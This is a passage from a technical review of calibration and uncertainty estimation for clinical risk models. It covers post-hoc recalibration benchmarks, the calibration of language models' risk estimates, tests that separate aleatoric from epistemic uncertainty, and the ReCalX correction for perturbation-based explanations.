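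The interval usually misses the true probability, even in the ambiguous group, where every scan has exactly a 50% chance of needing a cast. The number of scans that need a cast, out of 1,000, varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, but the interval is only one scan wide. It contains 50% only if exactly 500 of the calibration scans needed a cast, which happens about one time in 40.

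These intervals are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the member of the pair matching the outcome is calibrated. Nobody can identify that member until the outcome is known, and calibration describes averages over many patients. Van der Laan and Alaa stress that those averages are also taken over many possible calibration sets. A hospital has only one set, and for a given set the guarantee is only that the error shrinks as the set grows.

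The width of the interval measures how far one more label could move the calibration curve at that score. The interval is wide where calibration cases are scarce, so Vovk and Petej recommend keeping it instead of reporting only the merged value. But its width does not measure second-order uncertainty about the patient. In the mixed group, the interval is only 0.1 percentage points wide, although the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points.

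### Calibration during training

Developers can also aim for calibration during training. Label smoothing replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme ones, such as 0.05 and 0.95, and focal loss gives less weight to cases the model already predicts well. Manokhin and Grønhaug cite evidence that tuning a model's settings and then recalibrating it works better than doing either alone.

There is evidence that balancing the training data, a common remedy for rare events, damages calibration. Suppose 5% of patients have the event, and a developer discards patients without it until the two groups are equal in size. The odds of the event in the training data rise 19-fold, so the model predicts a risk of about 50% for a patient whose real risk is 5%.

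How much correction a model needs depends on its type, and results for neural networks have varied. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks predicted well-calibrated probabilities, unlike boosted trees and support vector machines. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the much larger networks then used for images were overconfident, and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that some newer image models were well calibrated without correction, and Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that several recent ones were underconfident on images like those they were trained on.

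### A comparison on nearly 1,800 tasks

*CalArena*, published in May 2026, is the largest comparison of post-hoc methods so far. Each of its 1,791 experiments pairs a data set with a trained model. The yes-or-no experiments come in three groups:

- 832 use 104 tables of data and eight established models, including logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two neural networks.
- 314 use 30 tables and 11 newer models, most of them networks that their developers had already trained on many other tables.
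- 13 use image networks and three collections of images, two of them medical (breast ultrasound and pneumonia).

The other 632 experiments have more than two classes. Berta and colleagues fitted each method to a model's predictions on one set of cases and tested it on another.

The experiments compared the methods by how much they improved the Brier score. This score suits the comparison because it can be split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. A correction that uses only the model's prediction cannot add resolution, because it has no new information about the patient, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. But a correction can reduce resolution by merging different predictions, and the Brier score accounts for this loss, while ECE does not.

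The table gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, for the yes-or-no experiments. Negative numbers mean the correction made the score worse.

| Method | Established models, tables | Newer models, tables | Image networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Smooth spline curve | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Platt scaling, log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
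| Venn–Abers, merged value | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling, probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Bins of equal size | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

The gains on image networks were about ten times those on tabular data. A gain of 0.034 on image networks is equivalent to removing an error of 18 percentage points from every prediction, while a gain of 0.0036 on tabular data is equivalent to removing an error of 6 points. Results on tabular data varied so much between data sets that the 95% confidence intervals for all the average gains include zero.

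Berta and colleagues rank the methods mainly by win rate, the average share of other methods that a method beats in an experiment, and they include the uncorrected model as a competitor. With the established models on tabular data, the uncorrected model won about half its comparisons and the best method only about 60%, so no correction helped consistently. With the newer models, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and the spline curve each won more than 70%, while the uncorrected model won less than half. On images, Platt scaling on the log-odds won more than 80% and the uncorrected model less than 20%.

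Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration performed best on average across the three groups. All three are smooth formulas with two or three parameters. Platt scaling did worse in every group when applied directly to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, as expected, because that version changes probabilities even when they are already well calibrated.

Methods that produce step functions did worse. On the established models, bins of equal size reduced ECE the most but ranked last on the Brier score, so choosing a method by ECE would have selected the most harmful one. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score slightly but raised the average log loss by 0.16, while Venn–Abers lowered it by 0.016. A few wrong predictions of 0% or 100% can produce such a difference. Joining the centres of the isotonic steps with straight lines improved the Brier score on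 tabular data but not on images, and it did not fix the increase in log loss.

General-purpose learning algorithms also made poor calibrators. Berta and colleagues trained three kinds of boosted trees to predict the outcome from the model's probability, and dedicated calibration methods generally did better. One of the three improved when they made its trees shallower and prevented its output from falling as the model's probability rose.

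With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling performed best overall. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which fit the same number of parameters but with weaker or less suitable penalties, barely outperformed temperature scaling, which fits only one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, calibrating each class separately made the predictions worse for every method tried except Platt scaling.

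### Where the benchmarks disagree

A smaller study by Manokhin and Grønhaug from January 2026 is more favourable to Venn–Abers. They applied five correction methods to 21 models on 30 tabular datasets and measured how much each method changed the log loss and Brier score.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases with lower log loss | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
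| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% | not among the best three |
| Isotonic regression | slight increase | not given | −3.7% |

The fifth method, a recent package called Pearsonify, made log loss much worse. Beta calibration helped more often than Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers had the best average because it produced fewer very bad results.

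Much of the disagreement comes from the two studies' different measures. A method can do well on average percentage change in log loss by greatly improving a few very bad models, and the 21 models include several weak ones, such as nearest neighbours, which can assign a probability of zero to the correct class. A method does well on a Brier score win rate if it makes frequent improvements, even small ones. Venn–Abers is a cautious choice when the model may be very bad, but beta calibration is usually at least as good for other models. Neither study tests the Venn–Abers intervals, since both combine the two endpoints of each interval into a single probability.

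The studies all indicate that good models may need no calibration. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's ranking by log loss, three of the strongest models (TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine) ranked above their calibrated versions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the calibrated versions, which learned from fewer cases because some of the training data was set aside for calibration. But a hospital with limited data faces the same trade-off. Manokhin and Grønhaug did no significance tests, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

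### Language models asked for clinical risks

A language model can produce a risk estimate from a patient's record, in words or numbers, without any training on that disease. Researchers have mostly tested how well such models rank patients by risk. *CURA* (2026), a paper on risk prediction from clinical notes, criticises earlier work on clinical language models for largely neglecting calibration.

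Researchers have found that the calibration of the stated risks ranges from very poor to fairly good. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* compares the two kinds of model on data about sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. After calibration, their scores were about as good as those of the best uncalibrated conventional models.

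The choice of calibration method affected decisions more than it affected the Brier score. Beta calibration and isotonic regression gave a clearly higher net benefit than Platt scaling, which squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling gave a lower net benefit than the raw outputs. If nearly all the risks fall on the same side of a decision threshold, almost every patient gets the same recommendation, even if the average risk is reasonable.

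Raw outputs are not always so extreme. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested how well versions of GPT and Gemini predicted which of about 2,200 students would screen positive on a questionnaire called the SDS. It compared them with two conventional models, logistic regression and XGBoost (a boosted-tree method).

| Model | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Brier score |
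|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.129 |
| GPT | 0.818 | −0.95 | 0.89 | 0.157 |
| Gemini | 0.834 | −1.21 | 1.04 | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | −1.39 | 0.96 | 0.174 |

The predicted risks from both language models had about the right spread but were much too high. With an intercept of −1.21, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 23%. The pattern was similar in a second group of students. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds would correct most of this error, but the developer would need outcomes from similar students to estimate that constant.

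A logistic regression's calibration intercept is normally 0 on its training data and should stay close to 0 on similar students. The value of −1.39 therefore suggests that something inflated its risks, perhaps extra weight on the positive cases during training, so this result doesn't show that language models are better calibrated than logistic regression. XGBoost is the more informative comparison, and it had the best Brier score in both groups.

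The most favourable result comes from *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which used a language model at three stages of treatment to estimate the risk of delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply that can follow bleeding from a burst artery in the brain. The calibration intercepts were −0.04, −0.24 and −0.35, and the slopes were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97. These are good values for a model without recalibration, but the confidence intervals are wide (0.44 to 1.18 for the first slope). The Brier scores were between 0.18 and 0.19. The reported sensitivity, specificity and predictive value imply that about 30% of the patients had the complication, so a forecast of 30% for everybody would have scored about 0.21. The model's risk estimates were therefore roughly right on average but did not distinguish very well between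 patients who developed the complication and those who did not.

### Random splits and new hospitals

Both large benchmarks used tabular datasets chosen for ordinary prediction tasks, in which the calibration and test cases come from the same source. Manokhin and Grønhaug also split the data so that each part had the same share of events, and deliberately excluded changes over time or between places. With such data, a method that corrects the average predicted risk on the calibration cases will almost certainly correct it on the test cases.

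At another hospital or in a later year, the event may be more or less common, and staff may measure the inputs differently or refer different patients. Ranking methods on random splits does not show which would work best after such changes. The Venn–Abers guarantee also no longer applies, because it requires the new patient to come from the same population as the calibration cases.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) shows how much calibration can change between datasets, using a system that combines a language model with a conventional one to diagnose appendicitis in children. On the internal data, from Regensburg, the system had an AUROC of 0.982, a calibration intercept of −0.06 and a slope of 0.51, so it ranked the children extremely well but its predicted risks were too extreme. On data from Düsseldorf, the intercept was −2.94 and the slope 1.11. The spread of the predicted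 risks was about right, but they were far too high, and a prediction of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 5%.

Platt scaling fitted in Regensburg would raise a prediction of 10% to 23%, which would be right for Regensburg. In Düsseldorf, a child with the same prediction would have a risk below 1%, so the correction would make a bad prediction worse. A prediction of 90% would fall to 74%, which would be an improvement but still far above the real Düsseldorf risk of less than 40%. Isotonic regression or beta calibration would have learned much the same correction from the Regensburg children. The best formulas in *CalArena* differ by less than 0.001 in average Brier score on tabular data, so for a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere, the choice of patients whose outcomes it uses for calibration matters far more than the choice among those formulas.

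## Experiments on separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Recalibration corrects predicted probabilities on average but doesn't show what data would improve the prediction for a given patient. Separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could show this. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on hospital records in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*. Their procedure collects more labelled cases if a patient's epistemic estimate is larger than the aleatoric one, and otherwise orders another kind of test. This rule makes sense only if the two estimates measure different things.

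### Nineteen methods on two collections of photographs

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods return a second-order distribution, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. The researchers used the entropy formulas to split each distribution into aleatoric and epistemic parts, then checked whether the two parts ranked the images differently. The rankings hardly differed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

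Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable. When a model is 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, its total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so neither kind can be large. Ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network trains on fewer of them. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that such causes explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

Further experiments tested each kind of estimate separately. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the estimates with how much people disagreed when labelling the same image, and nearly every method had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested how well the estimates distinguished normal images from artificially corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation,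 did best, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

The methods did much better on simpler tasks that need only the total uncertainty. Most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC at detecting the network's errors. When the methods could abstain on the most uncertain images, all but Mahalanobis scored above 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy on the rest. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation greatly improved calibration. Mucsányi and colleagues consider the best methods ready for use on such tasks, where an ordinary network is often nearly as good as more elaborate methods. They also warn against assuming that results on one data set will hold on another, because the ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the 13 tasks.

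### Changing one source at a time

A high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates may not be a failure. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that if the ambiguous cases are also the ones a model knows least about, correct estimates will be correlated. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric and epistemic parts on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with repeated human labels. This is almost as high as the correlations on CIFAR-10 that had looked like failures. The limit of 0.45 for ImageNet is also less firm than it seems, because it relies partly on the models' own epistemic estimates.

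De Jong and colleagues propose two requirements. An estimate is consistent if it rises with its own source of uncertainty, and orthogonal if it does not change when only the other source changes. Consistency alone is too weak a test, since a method could pass by reporting total uncertainty for both estimates.

To change epistemic uncertainty, they retrained each model on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training cases. Both manipulations lower accuracy, and the researchers use the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much uncertainty they added. Their score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, is

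UDE = ¼ · ( |ρ(a, A) − 1| + |ρ(e, E) − 1| + |ρ(a, E)| + |ρ(e, A)| ),

where a and e are the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates, A is the uncertainty added through the labels, E is the uncertainty added by removing data, and ρ is the correlation. A perfect method scores 0. One that reported total uncertainty twice would score about 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues tested four methods on photographs, wine measurements and brain recordings. With the entropy split, the methods' average errors were between 0.36 and 0.46, and nearly all of the error came from failures of orthogonality. When the network instead learned a variance for its log-odds, the average errors were between 0.51 and 0.73, which is no better than reporting the same number for both kinds of uncertainty. They name deep ensembles as the best current method, although Flipout, which samples some of the network's weights at random,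 had a lower average error (0.36 against 0.43).

The table gives the size of the correlation between each estimate and the loss of accuracy. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet scored 0.25.

| Manipulation | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data | 0.95 (should be 0) | 0.97 (should be 1) |
| More label noise | 1.00 (should be 1) | 0.02 (should be 0) |

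The epistemic estimate passed both tests, while the aleatoric estimate also reacted to the amount of data. When the researchers instead started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, both correlations that should have been 0 were above 0.9, and the total error was 0.55. Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain some of the overlap they found. Many medical image models also start from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, so this less favourable result is probably more relevant to them.

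The test has three weaknesses. A correlation ignores size, so a tiny but steady drift counts as much as a large one. The estimates are averages over a whole data set, so a method could pass while misjudging individual patients. The premise that label noise leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged is only partly right. With 100 similar patients, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for an estimated risk of 5% and 5 points for a risk of 50%. Shuffling labels moves risks towards 50%, so epistemic uncertainty measured as a variance should rise. Epistemic uncertainty measured by entropy (with natural logarithms) stays at about 1/(2n) for n patients, whatever their risk. The test is therefore fairer to the entropy split than to the variance split.

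### Data with a known posterior

A more direct check needs data for which the right answer is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (August 2026) created such data from 13 real tables in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs and, for each task, replaced the outcomes with values of a random function drawn from a known prior, plus noise of known variance. They then updated the same prior with the training cases to get the correct posterior, either exactly or by simulation. Combining the 13 tables with three kinds of prior, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training cases produced 312 tasks, each repeated ten times.

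Their standard of truth is posterior risk, the expected loss of a model's prediction averaged over all the functions that remain plausible after seeing the training data. For squared error it is

posterior risk = σ² + v + (ŷ − m)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, m and v are the mean and variance of the plausible functions' values for this case, and ŷ is the model's prediction. The noise is the aleatoric part and the other two terms are the epistemic part. Suppose the outcome is a laboratory value with a noise variance of 4, and the plausible functions average 10 with a variance of 1. If a model predicts 13, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 9 = 10. A method that reported only the spread of the plausible functions would give 1.

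Posterior risk also differs from regret, which Paplhám and colleagues use as their standard. Regret is the model's excess loss compared with the best possible prediction. If a model has seen almost no similar cases but predicts the right value by luck, its regret is zero. Its posterior risk is still high, because the data could not have shown that the prediction was right.

The 17 methods' epistemic estimates had average rank correlations with the truth of 0.16 to 0.69, and their aleatoric estimates had correlations of 0.42 to 0.86. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best on both kinds of estimate. One of them, SNGP-Het, is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. An evidential network and a method called DEUP did worst. The ranking stayed much the same across data sets, noise patterns and priors, although methods did somewhat better when the true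 function came from a prior like their own.

Wizgall and colleagues also corrected for the true correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty. The true noise variance and the true spread v had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 between a deep ensemble's two estimates and 0.46 between SNGP-Het's. By this standard, neither method's estimates were much more correlated than they should be. One boosted-tree method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00. If (ŷ − m)² counts as part of epistemic uncertainty, the excess over the true correlation is larger, at 0.10 for the ensemble and 0.17 for SNGP-Het.

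Seemingly minor modelling choices noticeably affected the results. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of a network can stretch distances, and in these experiments it helped keep dissimilar inputs apart. It raised the correlation with true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.10 for four methods that rely on a single network's internal features, but had no effect on ensembles or dropout. Changing how the networks in an ensemble expressed their mean and variance raised the correlation between the ensemble's two uncertainty estimates from 0.36 to 0.53.

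### Synthetic truth and useful proxies

Medical data may be much less favourable than these tables, which describe things like concrete, diamonds and wine. The tables' outcomes are numbers instead of yes-or-no events, and noise makes up only about 17 to 30% of their variance. By comparison, the language model that predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia left roughly 85 to 90% of the variance in the outcome unexplained. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to pick out when chance and missing information dominate to that degree. Hospital data also don't come from a known prior, so nobody can compute the correct posterior for them.

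Most other studies rely on proxy tasks, which work on real data but measure something different. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the new data and in the training data, and does not depend on the outcome. In active learning, where a model is used to choose which cases to label next, the ideal score is the improvement a new label would bring across all cases. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well they identified the cases with the most regret, then compared that ranking with the methods' rankings on the proxy tasks. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was 0.18 or less for detecting unfamiliar inputs and 0.18 for active learning. Even choosing images to label by their true regret worked poorly, often no better than choosing at random.

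Declining uncertain cases was the exception, with a correlation of 0.96, because the photographs with the highest total risk mostly also had the highest regret. Researchers cannot tell from such data whether separate estimates help. On two other image collections, where total risk and regret differed, combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than using the better estimate alone.

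Wizgall and colleagues showed that the choice of proxy can easily change which method ranks best. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking against the known truth, but red wines differ so much from white ones that distance from the training data alone was enough to identify them. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the rankings largely stopped matching. Ensembles now did best, with AUROCs of about 0.65, while the two Gaussian-process methods fell to about 0.54.

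Proxy tasks are still the right test when the task itself is the goal. For example, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes an epistemic score for each grade of diabetic eye disease, so that a clinic can refer patients when a model grading their photographs is uncertain about the serious grades in particular. If doctors took over the most uncertain 20% of photographs, the model would miss 30% of the serious cases left to it, compared with 34% for the usual epistemic score and 40% for total entropy. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the score's values are correct. The benefit also depended on the method. With Monte Carlo dropout in place of a Bayesian network, the same score was hardly better overall than the usual one, and another of the proposed scores did best.

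### Agreement with the theorems

The evidential network's poor result on the synthetic data fits the proofs that its spread depends largely on a setting chosen by the developer. The theorem about losses on single labels doesn't cover Gaussian processes, because they are Bayesian. The advantage of a matching prior is what we would expect from Bengs and colleagues' conclusion.

The experiments provide less evidence about the size of the spread, which is the main subject of the theorems. They evaluate the separate estimates using rankings and correlations, which would not change if a method halved all its epistemic estimates. A hospital therefore can't use these results to justify the width of an interval around a patient's risk.

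There is clearer support for the bias argument of Jiménez and colleagues. All 17 methods in the synthetic benchmark tracked the spread of the plausible functions better than the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the model's own error. The argument also implies that aleatoric estimates should start too high and fall as a model learns from more data. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, pretrained networks followed this pattern, but the aleatoric estimates of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 rose with more data. A likely reason is that a network trained on few images memorises them and becomes overconfident, so its estimates of randomness are low for all inputs.

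## How miscalibration distorts explanations

LIME and SHAP explain a network's predictions by querying it on altered inputs, such as X-rays with half the patches greyed out. The network may be even more overconfident on these inputs than on new patients' scans, and a hospital can't detect this by checking calibration on ordinary scans.

### Reactions to grey patches

The simplest attribution method is feature ablation, which removes each feature in turn and records how far the prediction changes. Suppose a network looks at an X-ray and predicts a 95% probability that the patient needs a cast, and the prediction falls to 70% when the method greys out one corner. The method credits that corner with 25 percentage points. But suppose 94% of patients whose scans have a grey corner and a 70% prediction do need a cast. Then hiding the corner removes almost no information about the patient, and with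 a calibrated model the corner would have received about 1 point. The other 24 points come from how the network reacts to grey patches.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse how such errors affect explanations, measure them in real networks and propose a correction. Their argument depends on the purpose of an explanation. Someone who wants to know how the network behaves should be told about all 25 points, because its output does fall that far, while someone who wants to know which parts of the scan carry information about the patient should be told about only 1 point. Miscalibration is a distortion only for the second purpose, which is the one Decker and colleagues have in mind.

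### Splitting a feature set's predictive power

Global explanations describe how much each feature matters for a model's performance over all cases. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features S as the amount by which the model's average log loss falls when it sees the features in S instead of none. They prove that

predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

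The baseline bias is the gap between the overall event rate and the model's prediction with every input blanked out. The information term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model's prediction given only S. The last term is the calibration error of those predictions. The baseline bias and the calibration error are both Kullback–Leibler divergences.

The result follows from how log loss splits. With only S visible, the loss is the calibration error plus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the prediction. With everything hidden, the model makes the same prediction for everybody, so its loss is the full uncertainty about the outcome plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the three terms.

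Suppose half the patients at a clinic need a cast. A fracture line is visible in half of all patients, and 80% of those patients need a cast, compared with 20% of the rest. The model returns 50% when it has no inputs, so there is no baseline bias. The table shows the predictive power of the fracture line, in bits, for three ways the model might respond to a missing age.

| Prediction with and without a fracture line, age blanked out | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
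|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 | −0.34 |

The model distinguishes the patients equally well in all three rows. But in the last row, its overconfidence makes the fracture line appear to worsen the predictions.

The baseline bias distorts explanations less than the calibration error does. If the model returned 90% with every feature blanked out, the bias would add 0.74 bits to every row. When Shapley values divide the predictive power among the features, this bias raises each feature's value by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The calibration error can change the ranking because it differs from one set of features to another.

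The split is exact if blanking everything out produces the same input for every case, as replacing features with zeros or averages does. A completely blurred photograph still contains some information, so with blur, the predictive power of a calibrated model is only the information that S adds to the blurred photograph.

If a model is calibrated on every altered input, its predictive power equals the information term. Decker and colleagues treat this as the ideal. However, calibration alone does not make a model informative. A model that returns the overall event rate for every input is calibrated, but every feature has a predictive power of zero.

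### The bound for a single explanation

Nobody can measure calibration for one patient, so Decker and colleagues instead bound how far miscalibration could shift an explanation such as a set of Shapley values:

(1/d) · ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

Here d is the number of features and φ(x) is the actual explanation. The ideal explanation φ*(x) is the one the same model would produce if it were calibrated on every altered input. CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

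At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is √(8 × 3.0) ≈ 4.9. A Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the squared difference is at most 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at 95% confidence. The second term falls below 4 only at confidence levels under about 86%. It also doesn't depend on the calibration error, so at 95% confidence it is still 4.9 when that error is zero and the actual and ideal explanations are identical.

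A weaker claim, about the average over patients, is easy to justify for Shapley values. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean squared error of a predicted probability is at most half its calibration error as measured here. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, so its mean squared error is at most 2 · CE_max, which is just the first term of the printed bound. Better calibration on altered inputs therefore limits the average distortion, but the printed bound gives no useful guarantee for a single patient.

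Even the ideal explanation can miss useful information in the input. For the mixed group of X-rays, a calibrated model may return 50% for every scan, altered or not. All its Shapley values would then be zero, even though each scan clearly shows whether the bone needs a cast.

### One temperature for each level of blanking

The correction that Decker and colleagues propose, ReCalX, extends temperature scaling by fitting a separate temperature for each level of blanking, meaning the share of features that the explanation method has altered. The method has four steps:

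1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% altered into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, take 200 held-out cases and make ten copies of each, with a random selection of features blanked out at that level.
3. Find the temperature that minimises log loss on those 2,000 copies.
4. When explaining a new prediction, apply to each altered input the temperature for its bin.

If LIME greys out 36 of an X-ray's 50 patches, the level is 72%, so the log-odds of the model's output are divided by the eighth temperature.

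They tested the method on four image networks and two kinds of network for tabular data. They measured calibration error on at least 5,000 new cases, using an estimator from Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues. The table gives the maximum error over all levels for the ImageNet photographs when zeros replace the hidden parts.

| Network | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
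| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP (trained on images with captions) | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the maximum error for the vision transformer and in seven of the eight tests on tabular data. One possible reason is that a network can be underconfident on intact inputs and overconfident on altered ones. A temperature fitted to intact inputs would then make all the predictions more extreme, which worsens the overconfidence on altered inputs. ReCalX reduced the maximum error in all 16 tests, though only from 0.083 to 0.077 for a residual network on credit data.

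For the vision transformer's errors, the average version of the bound limits the root-mean-square error of a Shapley value to 72 percentage points before ReCalX and about 12 points after it. The real errors may be far smaller. But the correct Shapley value of one image patch is often only a few points, so even the 12-point limit does not guarantee a correct ranking.

On ten tabular data sets, the error tended to rise steadily as more features were removed, while ResNet50's error was highest when only a small part of the photograph was missing. This difference is a good argument for using several temperatures instead of one.

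A separate temperature for each level still applies the same correction to all altered inputs at that level. Suppose a network is overconfident when the fracture is hidden and underconfident when a corner is hidden. Both alterations affect one patch in 50, so they share a temperature, and no single value can correct both. Pooling them also lets their errors partly cancel when researchers measure calibration, so the maximum error over levels can be lower than the theorem's CE_max, which treats each set of features separately.

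Decker and colleagues stress that ReCalX preserves the model's predictions, meaning that the most probable class stays the same. This is less reassuring in medicine, where decision thresholds are often far from 50%. If the temperature for intact inputs were 2, a predicted risk of 8% would become 23% and cross the 10% threshold used with ADNEX. If a hospital displayed the original 8% next to a ReCalX explanation, the contributions would also not add up to the displayed risk.

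### Whether the important features are important

Better probabilities on altered inputs are only useful if they lead to better explanations. To test whether they do, Decker and colleagues ranked the features by their Shapley values, averaged over 1,000 cases, then removed the top ones and trained a new network without them. If the ranking is good, the new network should do much worse.

On electricity price data, removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. Across all the data sets, wherever the two rankings differed, removing the features chosen with ReCalX raised the loss at least as much, and generally more, averaged over three random seeds.

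This is the most convincing of their experiments because it compares rankings and uses real outcomes, but it fits the theorem only loosely. The theorem concerns log loss, while the experiment ranked features by Shapley values of predictions, which involve no outcomes. Retraining also measures a feature's value to a new network rather than to the original one. If two blood tests carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can perform just as well without that test by learning to use the other.

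*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared explanations with human attention on 200 photographs. After calibration, the rank correlation with the regions that people considered important rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for Shapley values from DenseNet, but only from 0.19 to 0.21 for LIME. The share of positive importance inside a box around the labelled object also rose, by about 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The improvements are consistent across three networks but mostly small. Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of an explanation, because a network that recognises boats by the water around them should have an explanation that disagrees with people.

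### Measures of stability

Sensitivity measures how far an explanation moves when the input changes very slightly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses a worst-case version, which looks for the small change u, no larger than a radius r, that moves the explanation most:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖u‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x + u) − φ(x)‖.

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over random small changes. Both measures keep the model fixed, so neither shows how much an explanation would change if a hospital retrained its model.

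Decker and colleagues measured both on 200 ImageNet photographs. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs. Each cell in the table gives the sensitivity without and with ReCalX when zeros replace the hidden parts.

| Network | Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Average | 1.35 → 1.19 | 1.43 → 1.36 | 0.97 → 0.83 |
| ResNet50 | Maximum | 1.91 → 1.60 | 2.87 → 2.14 | 1.25 → 1.03 |
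| DenseNet121 | Average | 1.17 → 0.95 | 1.47 → 1.13 | 0.72 → 0.60 |
| DenseNet121 | Maximum | 1.65 → 1.10 | 2.65 → 1.54 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| Vision transformer | Average | 1.50 → 1.16 | 1.40 → 1.28 | 1.04 → 0.88 |
| Vision transformer | Maximum | 2.34 → 1.57 | 2.31 → 2.03 | 1.47 → 1.13 |
| SigLIP | Average | 1.22 → 0.96 | 1.43 → 1.22 | 1.14 → 0.92 |
| SigLIP | Maximum | 1.74 → 1.09 | 2.73 → 1.79 | 1.61 → 1.03 |

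ReCalX reduced average sensitivity by 5 to 23% and maximum sensitivity by up to 42%. With blur instead of zeros, the reductions were smaller, at 3 to 13% for the average and 7 to 19% for the maximum. Sensitivity fell in every comparison, but most of it remained.

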